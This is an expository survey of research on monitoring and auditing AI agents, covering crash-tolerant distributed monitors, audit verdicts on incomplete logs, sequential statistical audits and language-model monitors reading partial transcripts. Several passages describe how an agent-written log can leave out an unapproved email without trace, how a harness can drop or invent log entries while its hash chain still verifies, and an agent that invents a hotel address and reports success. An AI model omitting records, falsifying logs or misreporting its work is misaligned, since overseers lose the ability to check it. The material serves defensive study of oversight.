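Monitors can sometimes reach one decision without consensus if each gives its own opinion and a person or program combines the opinions. Pierre Fraigniaud, Sergio Rajsbaum and Corentin Travers studied this arrangement in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring in Distributed Systems* (2014). They require every monitor to answer without waiting for the others, since all the others may have crashed. They prove that "yes" and "no" are then not always enough. For every number k from 1 to n, there is a property that n monitors can check only if they have at least k possible opinions. They also give a method that needs at most k + 1 opinions.

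A simplified example of how two opinions can fail involves a rule that no temporary credential may be live. Monitor A sees an agent create a credential, B sees the agent revoke it, and C may see the agent create another. Each monitor posts its observation on a shared board, reads the board once and gives an opinion based on what is there. Consider two runs:

- There is no second credential. A reads the board before B posts and answers "violation". B reads both observations and answers "acceptable", which is correct.
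- There is a second credential. B posts its observation and crashes before giving an opinion. A reads the board before C posts and answers "acceptable". C reads all three observations and answers "violation", which is correct.

Both runs produce one "violation" and one "acceptable", so a person who sees only these opinions can't tell which run took place. Taking the more cautious opinion would raise a false alarm in the first run, and taking the more lenient one would miss a violation in the second. The person could decide correctly if each monitor also reported how many observations it had read. The first run would then produce "violation, based on one" and "acceptable, based on two", and the second would produce "acceptable, based on two" and "violation, based on three". In both runs, the opinion based on more observations is right.

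The person combining these extra opinions can use them to judge how much of the shared evidence each monitor had. A single monitor's "inconclusive" verdict instead describes what may still happen in a run. In 2016, Borzoo Bonakdarpour and colleagues, including Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers, showed that even a four-valued version of linear temporal logic gives inconsistent results for some rules when monitors can crash. They proposed a family of logics with 2k + 4 truth values, where k depends on the rule.

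## Logs from which records are missing

An auditor who reviews a run after it has ended has one advantage over a monitor, because the agent can no longer do anything to change the verdict. But part of the log may have been lost or never recorded, so the auditor has to work out what the surviving records can prove.

### Every run that fits the records

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that had to choose between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent sources supported BETA, with a weight of 2 each. Two reports supported DELTA, with a weight of 3 each, but both were copies of one wire story. An admission step decided which reports counted, and its rule was to count such copies once, so BETA should have led 4 to 3. In one run the step counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead 6 to 4. The system still answered BETA, because the agent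 that combined the reports had the same rule in its instructions and merged the copies itself.

An auditor can't tell from the correct answer or the public transcript whether the admission step broke its rule. A run in which the step worked properly could have produced the same transcript. Han considers every complete run that could have left exactly the surviving records. The violation is supported if all of these runs break the rule, ruled out if none do, and unknown if only some do.

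| Surviving records | Runs that fit them | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Complete admission log, with both copies counted | All break the rule | Supported |
| Complete admission log, with the copies merged | None breaks the rule | Ruled out |
| Public transcript only | Some break the rule | Unknown |

This is the test for a final verdict on a prefix, applied to missing past records instead of future events. Therefore, if an auditor loses some records and the rest stay unchanged, a definite verdict can become unknown, but it can never become the opposite verdict.

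To prove this, let E be the original evidence, E′ what remains after the loss, and W(E) the set of runs that fit E. Any run that fits E also fits E′, so W(E) is contained in W(E′). If every run in W(E′) breaks the rule, so does every run in W(E). A verdict of "supported" on E′ therefore implies "supported" on E, and the same holds for "ruled out". So if E supports a violation, E′ can't rule it out. The argument needs W(E) to contain at least one run, which it does as long as the records don't contradict one another.

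The proof also depends on how the auditor treats claims of completeness. Suppose the admission log has one entry for each copy, and the second entry disappears. If the auditor still assumes that the log is complete, the step will seem to have admitted only one copy, and the verdict will change from "supported" to "ruled out". Han therefore keeps a claim of completeness only if the remaining records still cover everything it refers to. Without such a claim, a missing record is never evidence that an event didn't happen.

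Han tested how often outcomes conceal violations by replaying runs from a fixed point with one mechanism deliberately broken. In 43 of 72 runs with a broken admission step, the system still answered correctly. The number rose to 58 when the models had more room to finish their answers. The tasks were artificial, so these figures don't show how common such cases are in deployed systems.

Language models don't reliably follow the three-verdict rule unprompted. Han gave one model 768 packages of evidence that were missing the decisive records, and it gave a definite verdict on 576 of them. In 138 of 1,152 comparisons between a package and a reduced version of it, the model switched to the opposite verdict. A prompt that explained the rule eliminated these reversals and cut unsupported verdicts to 53 of 533, but with this prompt the model returned usable output for only 78% of all packages.

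### Why a monitor must sometimes abstain

A monitor that has to answer at fixed times may be unable to search for missing records, as an auditor with no deadline can. Kekatos and colleagues prove that the monitor then faces a three-way conflict. They consider several machines that send reports of events to one verifier. The reports can take any length of time to arrive, and the theorem allows for an adversary that can suppress some of them. The machines are honest and authenticated, so any event reported to the verifier really happened.

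The theorem covers violations that a finite set of events can prove and no further event can undo. For example, suppose a company's agents may not spend more than $10,000 a day in total. Payments of $6,000 on machine A and $5,000 on machine B on the same day prove a violation, and no later payment changes that. The theorem also covers violations of rules that limit how many machines may do something within a period, or that forbid a certain order of steps across machines.

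Kekatos and colleagues call a monitor decisive if it never answers "unknown", and available if it answers by every deadline. No monitor can be sound, decisive and available at once when the proof of a violation needs events from at least two machines. Two runs are enough to show why:

- In the first run, A pays $6,000 and B pays $5,000, but B's report never reaches the verifier.
- In the second run, A pays $6,000 and B pays nothing.

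At the deadline, the verifier's only evidence in both runs is A's payment. An available and decisive monitor must therefore give the same answer in both, either "violation" or "no violation". That answer is wrong in one of them, because only the first run contains a violation.

The conflict disappears if one machine holds all the evidence, because nothing has to be sent between machines. It also disappears if delays have a known limit, because the monitor can draw a conclusion from silence beyond that limit, or if the monitor has no deadline and can wait. Otherwise, a company that wants correct answers on time has to accept "unknown" as a possible answer.

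### What each remedy establishes

But the monitor doesn't always have to return "unknown". Kekatos and colleagues combine several remedies, each for a different gap in the evidence.

A verifier can use sequence numbers to detect missing events. Each machine numbers its events 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a verifier that holds events 11 and 13 from one machine can infer that event 12 exists, but not whether it is lost or just late. If event 13 is the machine's last of the day and doesn't arrive, the verifier has no later number from which to detect the gap.

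Periodic reports cover that case. Once in every time window, each machine sends its highest number so far and the current time. After receiving "13 at 10:05", the verifier can conclude that events 1 to 13 are everything the machine did up to 10:05. The verifier can also use these reports to confirm that a machine was idle. Some message of this kind is unavoidable, because if a machine sends nothing during a window, no sound monitor can rule out a violation in that window that the machine could have helped to cause.

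When a machine's reports stop, the verifier has to assume a limit on how long a report can take to arrive. Once that limit has passed, it marks the machine's evidence as unavailable and returns "unknown" for any question that depends on it. The evidence may still arrive later, because the network may only be slow. The verifier must time the wait with its own clock, since a fault that cuts off the machine would also cut off any time signal the machine sends.

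A machine that the company has retired sends nothing either. Suppose four machines each have to scan a different database every hour, and the third stops sending records. It may have left the system before scanning its database, which is a violation, or it may have scanned the database and then lost its connection. Even a perfect list of reachable machines would be the same in both cases. The verifier can tell the two cases apart if machines send a numbered record whenever they join or leave, over the same protected path as their other evidence.

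In the short period after a machine falls silent but before its timeout expires, a monitor that reports "no violation so far" may still be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues therefore stamp each verdict with the latest time up to which the verifier has complete evidence from every machine. If the evidence is complete to 10:05 for A, 10:04 for B and 10:01 for C, the verdict is "no violation up to 10:01". If C stays silent, the stamp stays at 10:01, and the verdict remains correct but becomes less useful as time passes. Such a verdict can be final while the system is still running, because honest machines can't add events to a period that their reports have already closed.

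### What the remedies cost

Kekatos and colleagues tested the protocol on a simulated swarm of four robots, with missions planned by a language model. Three rules applied to the swarm as a whole: a ban on jointly assembling certain information, a shared limit on emissions, and a requirement to get authorisation before entering a sensitive zone. Missions run with no fault, with one lost event, and with one silenced robot produced nine violations in total.

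The main measure was the number of false all-clears, meaning missed violations where the monitor certified its evidence as complete. Monitors that each watched a single robot gave a false all-clear on all nine violations. A central monitor that didn't track missing evidence gave three, and the full protocol gave none. Without using sequence gaps, the protocol gave one false all-clear after the lost event. Without using the verifier's clock, it gave two when a robot was silent.

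A further test varied what the robots sent. The table shows the results at four events per robot per window.

| Sent by each robot | Bytes per window | False all-clears | "Unknown" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events and the periodic report | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half the events and the periodic report | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| The periodic report only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
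| All events, no periodic report | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Leaving out the periodic report reduced traffic by less than 7% and caused 25 false all-clears. Leaving out events caused no false all-clears, but it left the monitor unable to detect violations or clear the robots. The report's size doesn't depend on the number of events, so its share of the traffic fell from 19% at one event per window to under 2% at sixteen.

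Membership records made a similar difference. A monitor that treated silent robots as departed gave 24 false all-clears. One that treated them as current members gave none, but left open 27 verdicts that departures had already settled. A monitor with membership records made neither mistake.

The researchers also destroyed a coordinator, an intermediate machine that collects evidence from several robots, along with everything it had not yet passed on. When the coordinator had assigned the sequence numbers, they disappeared with it and the loss stayed hidden for 22 successive verdicts. When the robots had assigned them, it stayed hidden for seven. Only stamped verdicts avoided false all-clears, but they lagged an average of 4.3 verdict intervals behind the present. Recovering the lost evidence required the robots to keep their events until the verifier, not just the coordinator, had confirmed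 receipt.

Processing added little delay. The median time to a verdict was 3.7 milliseconds, or 42 milliseconds on a link that lost 10% of messages and resent them. But the tests of reporting, membership and destruction used simulated transport and timing. The reference answers also came from essentially the same code as the monitors' verdicts, so the experiments tested whether evidence arrived, not whether the rules were right.

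All of these guarantees depend on machines not forging, altering or leaving out their own events. A machine that never assigns a number to an event leaves no gap in the numbering, so detecting the omission requires an independent witness.

### An unaltered log may be incomplete

This assumption is a serious problem for AI agents, because the software under audit often writes the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) considers a firm that states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent writes the firm's log, which lists only approved emails. If the agent also sent one unapproved email and left it out of the log, the claim would be false but the records would be identical, so a sound auditor can't confirm the claim from them. This holds for any log that only the audited party writes. Auditing a random sample of the log doesn't help, because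 the unapproved email has no entry to draw.

A tamper-evident log, which companies often offer as the answer, can prove that nobody has altered the entries, but not that every event was recorded. In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain. The proof requires an outside party to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint, because otherwise the writer could change an entry and rebuild the whole chain. The omitted email was never in the chain, so every signature and fingerprint is valid in both histories. Financial auditors likewise run separate checks that recorded events occurred and that every event was recorded.

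*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent's harness, the program that calls tools for the model and writes the log. The researchers made the harness leave one of the model's replies out of the log in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain verified in all 28. They also kept a ledger outside the harness, which recorded the harness's traffic with the model and the processes it started. Comparing the log with this ledger exposed the falsification in all 28 runs.

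Records also go missing by accident. The harness of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 unmodified runs, either for this reason or for one similar reason. Dai and colleagues used language models to review the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

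An outside ledger seems practical. In 84 further runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, it revealed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The ledger needed slightly more storage than the logs it checked, although the researchers' own version took 2.8 times as much. The ledger works only if the harness can't write to it or bypass it. It also leaves some things out. For example, the output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the ledger contains only that process's exit code.

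With independent records, proving a claim false takes much less evidence than proving it true. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which every external email must pass through a mail gateway and an authorisation server records each approval. The gateway's records show that one email went out, and the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. If the server's log is complete for the period and contains no approval, that email contradicts the firm's claim, whatever other records are missing.

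The auditor can't decide about a second email because the server's log for that hour is lost. A third email appears at the gateway but not in the agent's log. The auditor can't decide about this one either, because a person may have sent it from the same account. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every email at the gateway with an approval. Even then, the records wouldn't show whether the person who approved an email understood it.

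### Which records should exist

The auditor also needs to know which records to expect. An agent whose request was refused has no result to record, so its missing result isn't a gap. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing in advance which records each event requires and when they are due. The auditor then reports the records due by a cutoff as complete, incomplete or unknown.

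"Final Verdicts on Incomplete Records in AI Oversight" describes a constructed case in which an agent disables an account and the record of the final result is due at time 30. At time 31 the record is missing, so the verdict is "incomplete". The record arrives at time 40, and at time 41 the verdict is "complete". The first verdict is still correct for its cutoff, and the record still missed its deadline, even though it describes an event at time 24. To reach a verdict of "incomplete", the auditor must be able to rule out the record's presence anywhere in the evidence received. An unsuccessful search isn't enough, because the record may be somewhere the auditor hasn't looked. To claim that the record never arrived, the auditor also needs a reliable history of receipts, since someone may have deleted it after it arrived.

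The auditor can meanwhile settle part of the question. The algorithm in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* by Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) checks as much of a policy as the current log allows and outputs the rest as a residual policy, to be checked when the log grows. The method can express all the clauses of the US medical privacy rule that concern the transmission of data. Garg and colleagues prove that if the log contains every relevant action, the algorithm enforces all safety rules and all rules that a finite record can show to be satisfied.

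### What a record must state

A complete and truthful log can still fail to answer a legal question. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a record can support a finding about specific events only if it assigns those events to the relevant legal categories and states the relation the finding depends on. The table gives three examples.

| Question | What a plain action log shows | What the record must add |
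|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company's systems? | The agent sent a file | The category of the data, and whether the channel leads outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | The agent acted at a certain time | Who had authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Was the agent's delegated authority valid? | The agent used a permission | Who granted it, for what and until when, and whether anyone had revoked it |

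Neither categories nor relations are enough alone. In the earlier example of the deal room and the trading desk, the relations are needed to show that a message drew on the files, and the categories to show that the files were confidential.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee them. A log could satisfy Article 12 yet provide no evidence that anyone could intervene. The criterion is a minimum, since the labels in a record may be wrong. It is also close to true by definition, because no one can derive a fact from a record that doesn't determine it. The more interesting question is how often real logs lack the necessary information. A planned experiment would give expert panels the same cases with plain logs, with relations added, and with both relations and categories added.

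The overseer also needs to record its own verdict. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that later readers should be able to explain a decision, see its limits, derive it again and challenge it. The record must therefore include why the matter was unsettled, who decided it and under which rule, what the decision doesn't establish, and how to contest it.

Software can check only the form of such a record. A standard validator accepted one in which the claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. Brandes added stricter checks that caught every defect of this kind in a set of synthetic records, but a false record still passed every check. Testing whether a record is true requires comparing it with evidence that the decision-maker didn't write.

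## Statistical audits that may stop early

Comparing records with independent evidence is slow, so an auditor who plans to check 1,000 of an agent's actions will want to stop as soon as the result is clear. If the rule is that the agent fails with more than 10 violations among those actions, the auditor can stop at the eleventh, because no later action can change the result. An auditor can often stop much sooner by asking instead how often the agent breaks the rules in general. The answer may then be wrong, but the auditor can limit the risk of error in advance.

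### Weighing each action as it comes

Suppose a violation rate of 1% is acceptable and a rate of 5% is not. After each action, the auditor calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a rate of 5% divided by their probability at a rate of 1%. The ratio starts at 1. A violation multiplies it by 5, and a clean action multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Once the ratio reaches 20, the auditor reports that the rate is too high.

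Two violations are enough to end the audit if at most five clean actions come before the second, because 25 × 0.96⁵ is above 20. Three violations are enough with up to 44 clean actions, and four with up to 83. An audit planned for 1,000 actions could therefore end within the first seven.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, adds a lower threshold so that the auditor can also stop with good news. With a lower threshold of 1/20, the auditor accepts the agent after 73 clean actions in a row. The test has two error rates:

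- The false-alarm rate is the chance of reporting an excessive rate when the true rate is 1%. An upper threshold of 20 keeps it at or below 1/20.
- The miss rate is the chance of accepting the agent when the true rate is 5%. A lower threshold of 1/20 keeps it at or below 1/20.

An auditor who fixes the number of actions in advance needs 181 to keep both errors within 5%. Wald's test needs fewer than 112 on average if the true rate is 5%, and fewer than 123 if it is 1%. An individual audit can still run past 181. Progress is slowest when the true rate is near 2.5%, because the ratio then tends neither to rise nor to fall.

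### Why constant inspection is safe

The false-alarm limit holds even if the auditor looks at the ratio after every action. To see why, treat the ratio as the wealth of a bettor who starts with $1 and bets against the 1% hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the next action multiplies the bettor's wealth on average by

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1,

so the game is fair. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching $20. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the average final wealth is at most $1. If more than one bettor in 20 reached $20, the average would be higher than that. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, and this already allows for every look along the way. If the true rate is below 1%, the game is unfavourable to the bettor and the chance is lower still.

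Statisticians call the bettor's wealth an e-process. In general, an e-process for a hypothesis is a sequence of non-negative numbers E₁, E₂, …, each calculated from the data so far, whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops, provided the hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) uses the same betting picture for a single e-value, where large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that if the hypothesis is true,

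P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), testing with likelihood ratios in this way is equivalent to Wald's test without the lower threshold.

The hypothesis must limit the chance of a violation at each action, given everything that happened before, and not just the average rate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an example in which a single coin toss decides whether an agent succeeds or fails at every mission. Each mission has a 50% chance of success, but a bettor who multiplies their wealth by 1.5 at every success has more than $20 after eight missions half the time. After the first success, the chance of another is 100%, so the game is no longer fair. As long as the limit holds at each action, the results may depend on one another in any way.

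### Repeated looks at an ordinary interval

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time when the sample size is chosen in advance. An auditor who recalculates it after every observation has many chances to get an interval that misses the true value. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

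Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, measured the effect with poker results from 15 language-model configurations. They shifted the payoffs so that each set averaged exactly zero, then drew 2,000 simulated leaderboard entries of 5,000 hands each. A monitor recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onward and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. It falsely identified 1,227 entries (61%) as winning or losing, half of them within 59 hands.

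The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with at least the stated probability, all contain the true value. Li and colleagues calculated two kinds of confidence sequence from the hands behind each false claim. The first kind included zero for all 1,227 claims, and the second for all but one.

These results are only partly reassuring. The second kind is only approximately valid for a limited number of hands, and when used alone to monitor the entries, it produced false claims about 10.4% of them, twice the intended rate. The first kind produced no false claims, but its guarantee requires a limit on the payoffs that does not come from the data. The simulation set that limit from the observed payoffs, so this result isn't evidence of an exact guarantee.

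Continuous monitoring of AI judges has the same problem. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares ways to detect a change in a language-model judge. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An e-process raised them on 3%. A better-calibrated classical method also controlled false alarms, but it missed a subtle shift toward lenient scores.

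### Audits that choose their next case

So far, the auditor has taken actions as they come. In practice, people who test AI systems often look for weaknesses, using each result to decide what to test next, and they may stop after 10 to 50 cases. Such a sample can't show how well the system performs on average, because the testers chose difficult cases.

Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a group of cases that makes up at least a fraction ε of the population and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold q. Their procedure tests two opposed hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find one within a budget of m cases and then keep selecting cases from failing groups.

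The audit repeats these steps:

1. The auditor chooses a group, using any method and all the results so far.
2. The auditor draws a random case from that group and scores the system's answer.
3. The score updates an e-process against the model's hypothesis. If it reaches 1/α, the audit ends with a finding that the system has a failure mode.
4. From case m onward, the score also updates an e-process against the auditor's hypothesis. If that one reaches 1/α, the system passes.

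The auditor may choose groups freely because, under the model's hypothesis, the system's accuracy is at least q on every eligible group, so every bet is fair at best. The two tests don't need a correction for testing twice, because at most one of the two hypotheses can be true.

The size of the bet affects how soon the audit can stop. Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen group is 75%. Each wrong answer then multiplies the wealth by 1.67, so six in a row are enough to reach 20. If the auditor bets on an accuracy of 35%, three in a row are enough, but one correct answer loses more than half the wealth. In the paper's simplest statistic, this bet is fixed in advance, while a more flexible one uses an accuracy estimated from earlier results. Each also has a version that divides the starting dollar among bets that begin at different times, so that an auditor who needs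 time to find the weak group doesn't lose everything on early guesses.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the auditor's hypothesis can't be tested usefully before case m. Until then, any valid test rejects it with probability at most α, even when it is false. The proof compares two audits that choose the same groups up to that point, after which the auditor finds a failure mode in only one of them. Any test must treat the two audits alike while their results look the same, just as the monitor in the database case had to treat the backup and the theft alike.

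The main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with simulated right and wrong answers. In three of the four settings, the simulated system was worse at chemistry. The auditor could label at most 250 questions and had a budget m of 40. An adaptive auditor that learned where the system failed detected the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. It did best with the statistic that combined estimated accuracy with staggered bets. An auditor given the weak group at the start needed only 15 to 25 questions.

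One test on real data used information about patients' social circumstances that a language model had extracted from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without access to the category scores, and auditing with the same statistic again took the fewest cases. An experiment with bird photographs, which also used simulated scores, gave similar results.

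A pass is much weaker than a finding of failure. It rejects the claim that every group the auditor chose from case m onward was a failing one, so choosing an acceptable group at the right time can be enough to produce a pass. In the GPQA experiment, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass corresponds to the absence of failure modes if the auditor's strategy is certain to find any that exist, but only in the limit as the budget grows. A budget of 40 cases gives no such assurance. If the auditor invents test cases instead of drawing them from real use, the verdict applies to the invented population. The experiments used only automated auditors, so they don't show how well people would choose.

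### A verdict about a process

An audit's verdict can be wrong even if every assumption holds, unlike a monitor's verdict on a bad prefix. An auditor who rejects the hypothesis when the e-process reaches 20 has up to a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is true. A company that audits 200 acceptable agents can therefore expect up to 10 false alarms on average.

The verdict is also about the process that produces the actions, so a finding that an agent's violation rate is too high doesn't show whether its next action will be a violation or how an unfinished run will end. Even at a rate of 5%, 19 in 20 actions are not violations.

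*E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to a single run, which a verifier scores after every step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the test statistic is the probability of those scores among unsuccessful runs divided by their probability among successful ones. If both distributions are known, an alarm threshold of 1/α limits false alarms to a fraction α of the runs that would have succeeded. Another version sets the threshold from past runs, and its guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of those runs. Neither version limits the share of alarms that are wrong, because that also depends on how often runs fail.

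### A certificate that survives 340 failures

An audit can also certify that a system is good enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues test the hypothesis that an agent system's chance of success never exceeds p₀. After each mission, they multiply the wealth by

1 + λ(y − p₀),

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. With p₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.625, a success multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a failure halves it. These are exactly the factors in Wald's test of a 90% success rate against 80%. The system earns its certificate when the wealth reaches 20.

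In simulations of 8,000 systems with a success rate of exactly 80%, at most 4.71% ever earned a false certificate at any of the six bet sizes tested. One simulated system earned its certificate at mission 14 and kept it even when the researchers later gave it 340 consecutive failures.

The reported wealth figures are consistent with 60 successes followed by the 340 failures, using the largest of the six bets. The overall success rate in that sequence is 15%, although the certificate is for a rate above 80%. With this bet, 14 successes in a row are enough for a certificate, and a system with a success rate of exactly 80% starts with such a streak 4.4% of the time.

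Bhardwaj and colleagues consider the lasting certificate correct, and statistically they are right. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20, so later losses don't invalidate the crossing. But the rejected hypothesis was that the chance of success had never been above 80%. Rejecting it supports the claim that the chance exceeded 80% at some point, which is compatible with any number of later failures.

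The certificate therefore justifies recording that the system passed, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to keep using the system. According to the paper, a certificate applies only to the missions, model versions and arrangement of agents that produced it. A model upgrade invalidates it, and the researchers don't know how fast it loses its value as conditions change. They suggest requiring the system to requalify continuously.

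The underlying evidence is more useful than the certificate. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) shows that once an efficient sequential test switches from "not rejected" to "rejected", it stays there, while the e-process behind it keeps changing. An operator could publish the e-process's current value next to the certificate and use a separate alarm to decide whether use should continue.

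A method that E. S. Page published in 1954 can provide the alarm. To detect a drop in the success rate from at least 80% to 50%, the operator multiplies a running score by 2.5 after each failure and by 0.625 after each success. Before each mission, the operator raises any score below 1 back to 1, so a long run of successes can't hide later failures. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 1,000, it takes at most eight consecutive failures to trigger it, so it would have sounded 332 failures before the end of the simulated run. While the success rate stays at 80% or more, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 missions.

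The operator gives up the permanent 5% limit because an alarm that runs forever will eventually go off by mistake. This is acceptable if the response can be reversed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists recalibration, human review and suspension of a single feature among the possible responses.

### Outcomes that arrive months later

These tests assume that the auditor can score each action soon after it happens. But a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains weeks later, and a loan may take years to default. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its known outcome the blind period.

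Delay can bias a test even when every outcome eventually arrives. Suppose an agent approves 1,000 payments and 10 are violations, which is exactly the acceptable rate. All 10 victims complain within a week, but the bank has confirmed only 100 of the good payments by then. If the auditor scores outcomes as they arrive, the likelihood ratio is 5¹⁰ × 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 158,000, and the auditor rejects an acceptable agent. If complaints take longer than confirmations, the auditor may instead see 73 clean payments in a row and accept a bad agent.

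Delays can also differ between the systems under comparison. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) explains that in a randomised experiment, the treatment can affect which participants have an outcome by a given date. This makes most of the usual sequential methods invalid. Which treatment looks better may also depend on how long the researchers wait. The paper's method supports claims about what is known so far, and is not meant for stopping the experiment early and declaring a winner.

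In the payment example, the auditor could define a violation as a complaint within 90 days and score each payment in order once its 90 days have passed. The false-alarm guarantee then holds for that definition, but every verdict is at least 90 days behind the agent's current behaviour.

Companies often use proxy measures in the meantime, such as changes in the kinds of transaction the system receives or in the scores it gives them. Solozobov tested several on about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset, with artificial changes and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The combined measures detected every change that affected the transactions' observable features, but missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent.

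When honest and fraudulent payments have the same observable features, the total variation distance between them is zero, so no improvement to such proxies can close this gap. A model's confidence is also an unreliable substitute. Accuracy estimates based on it assume that confidence still matches outcomes, and they tend to be too high when it no longer does.

Solozobov also combines the completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness of the evidence into a score between 0 and 1, and treats anything below 0.5 as insufficient. After 60 days without new outcomes, the score was 0.242 when the meaning of the features had changed and 0.418 when nothing had. Evidence can become too old to support a decision even if the system is working as well as before. Solozobov chose the threshold and weights, and a company would need to set them for its own case.

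A proxy alarm is a good reason to investigate or place a hold, but the absence of one is not evidence that outcomes are still good. The bank can get better evidence by promptly calling the customers from a random sample of recent payments and running Wald's test on their answers. This works for facts that already exist, such as whether a customer recognises a payment, but it can't reveal whether a borrower will default next year.

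## Language-model monitors given part of a transcript

A monitor that reads an agent's transcript as it grows often has to decide within minutes. It can make mistakes because the decisive evidence hasn't appeared yet, or because it makes poor use of evidence that has. A more capable model could use the available evidence better, but it couldn't supply what is missing. Researchers who test language models on partial transcripts cut the transcripts at different points, so their scores reflect different mixtures of the two problems.

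### Evidence already in the transcript

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do something harmful although nobody has attacked or misled them. The benchmark has 596 runs with an average of 24 steps. In one run, an agent looks up the addresses of several Miami hotels. One lookup returns nothing, but the agent invents the missing address and reports that it found them all.

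For the test on partial transcripts, Wang and colleagues cut 400 unsafe runs just after the first risky action and added 400 prefixes drawn at random from safe runs. Every unsafe prefix therefore contains an action that makes the run unsafe. In the hotel example, the prefix would include both the failed lookup and the invented address.

The best macro-F1 on prefixes was 64.43 out of 100, from GPT-5.5, and the best on full runs was 80.34, from Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores are not directly comparable because they come from different models and because the full-run test had 400 unsafe runs but only 136 safe ones, which also affects macro-F1. The underlying counts, which can be calculated from the published accuracy and F1 figures, allow a fairer comparison.

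| Model | Transcript | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full run | 350 of 400 (88%) | 33 of 136 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prefix | 161 of 400 (40%) | 26 of 400 (7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Full run | 342 of 400 (86%) | 55 of 136 (40%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Prefix | 180 of 400 (45%) | 52 of 400 (13%) |

Both models raised far fewer alarms, both correct and false, on prefixes than on full runs. They may have become worse at telling safe from unsafe, or they may have required more evidence before raising an alarm. Yes-or-no answers can't distinguish between these explanations. Full runs also contain more to detect, since unsafe runs average more than two risky steps. Still, both models missed more than half of the unsafe prefixes, even though each of those prefixes included the risky action.

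A correct verdict on a full run doesn't prove that the monitor found the reason for it. When Wang and colleagues asked for the risky steps in full runs, Sonnet scored 59 out of 100, even though answers within three steps of the right one counted as correct. Human evaluators scored 90. Some specialised safety filters flagged very few of the prefixes. Qwen3Guard, used with its standard instructions, flagged 7 of the 400 unsafe ones.

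*The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes a similar test on written reasoning. Three models answered 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. The researchers combined the judgments of physicists and language models to find the first false step in each, and concluded that 107 solutions contained one. Eight models then looked for errors without access to the correct answers. In one condition, they read the complete solution and gave a single verdict. In the other, they saw one step at a time and judged each before seeing the next, and a solution counted as flagged if the model objected to any step.

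The monitors were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound solutions they passed. Their mean score was 0.614 when checking stepwise and 0.637 when checking complete solutions. They missed 42% of the flawed solutions when checking stepwise, compared with 38% when checking complete solutions, and named the exact first false step in 20% of the flawed solutions, compared with 26%.

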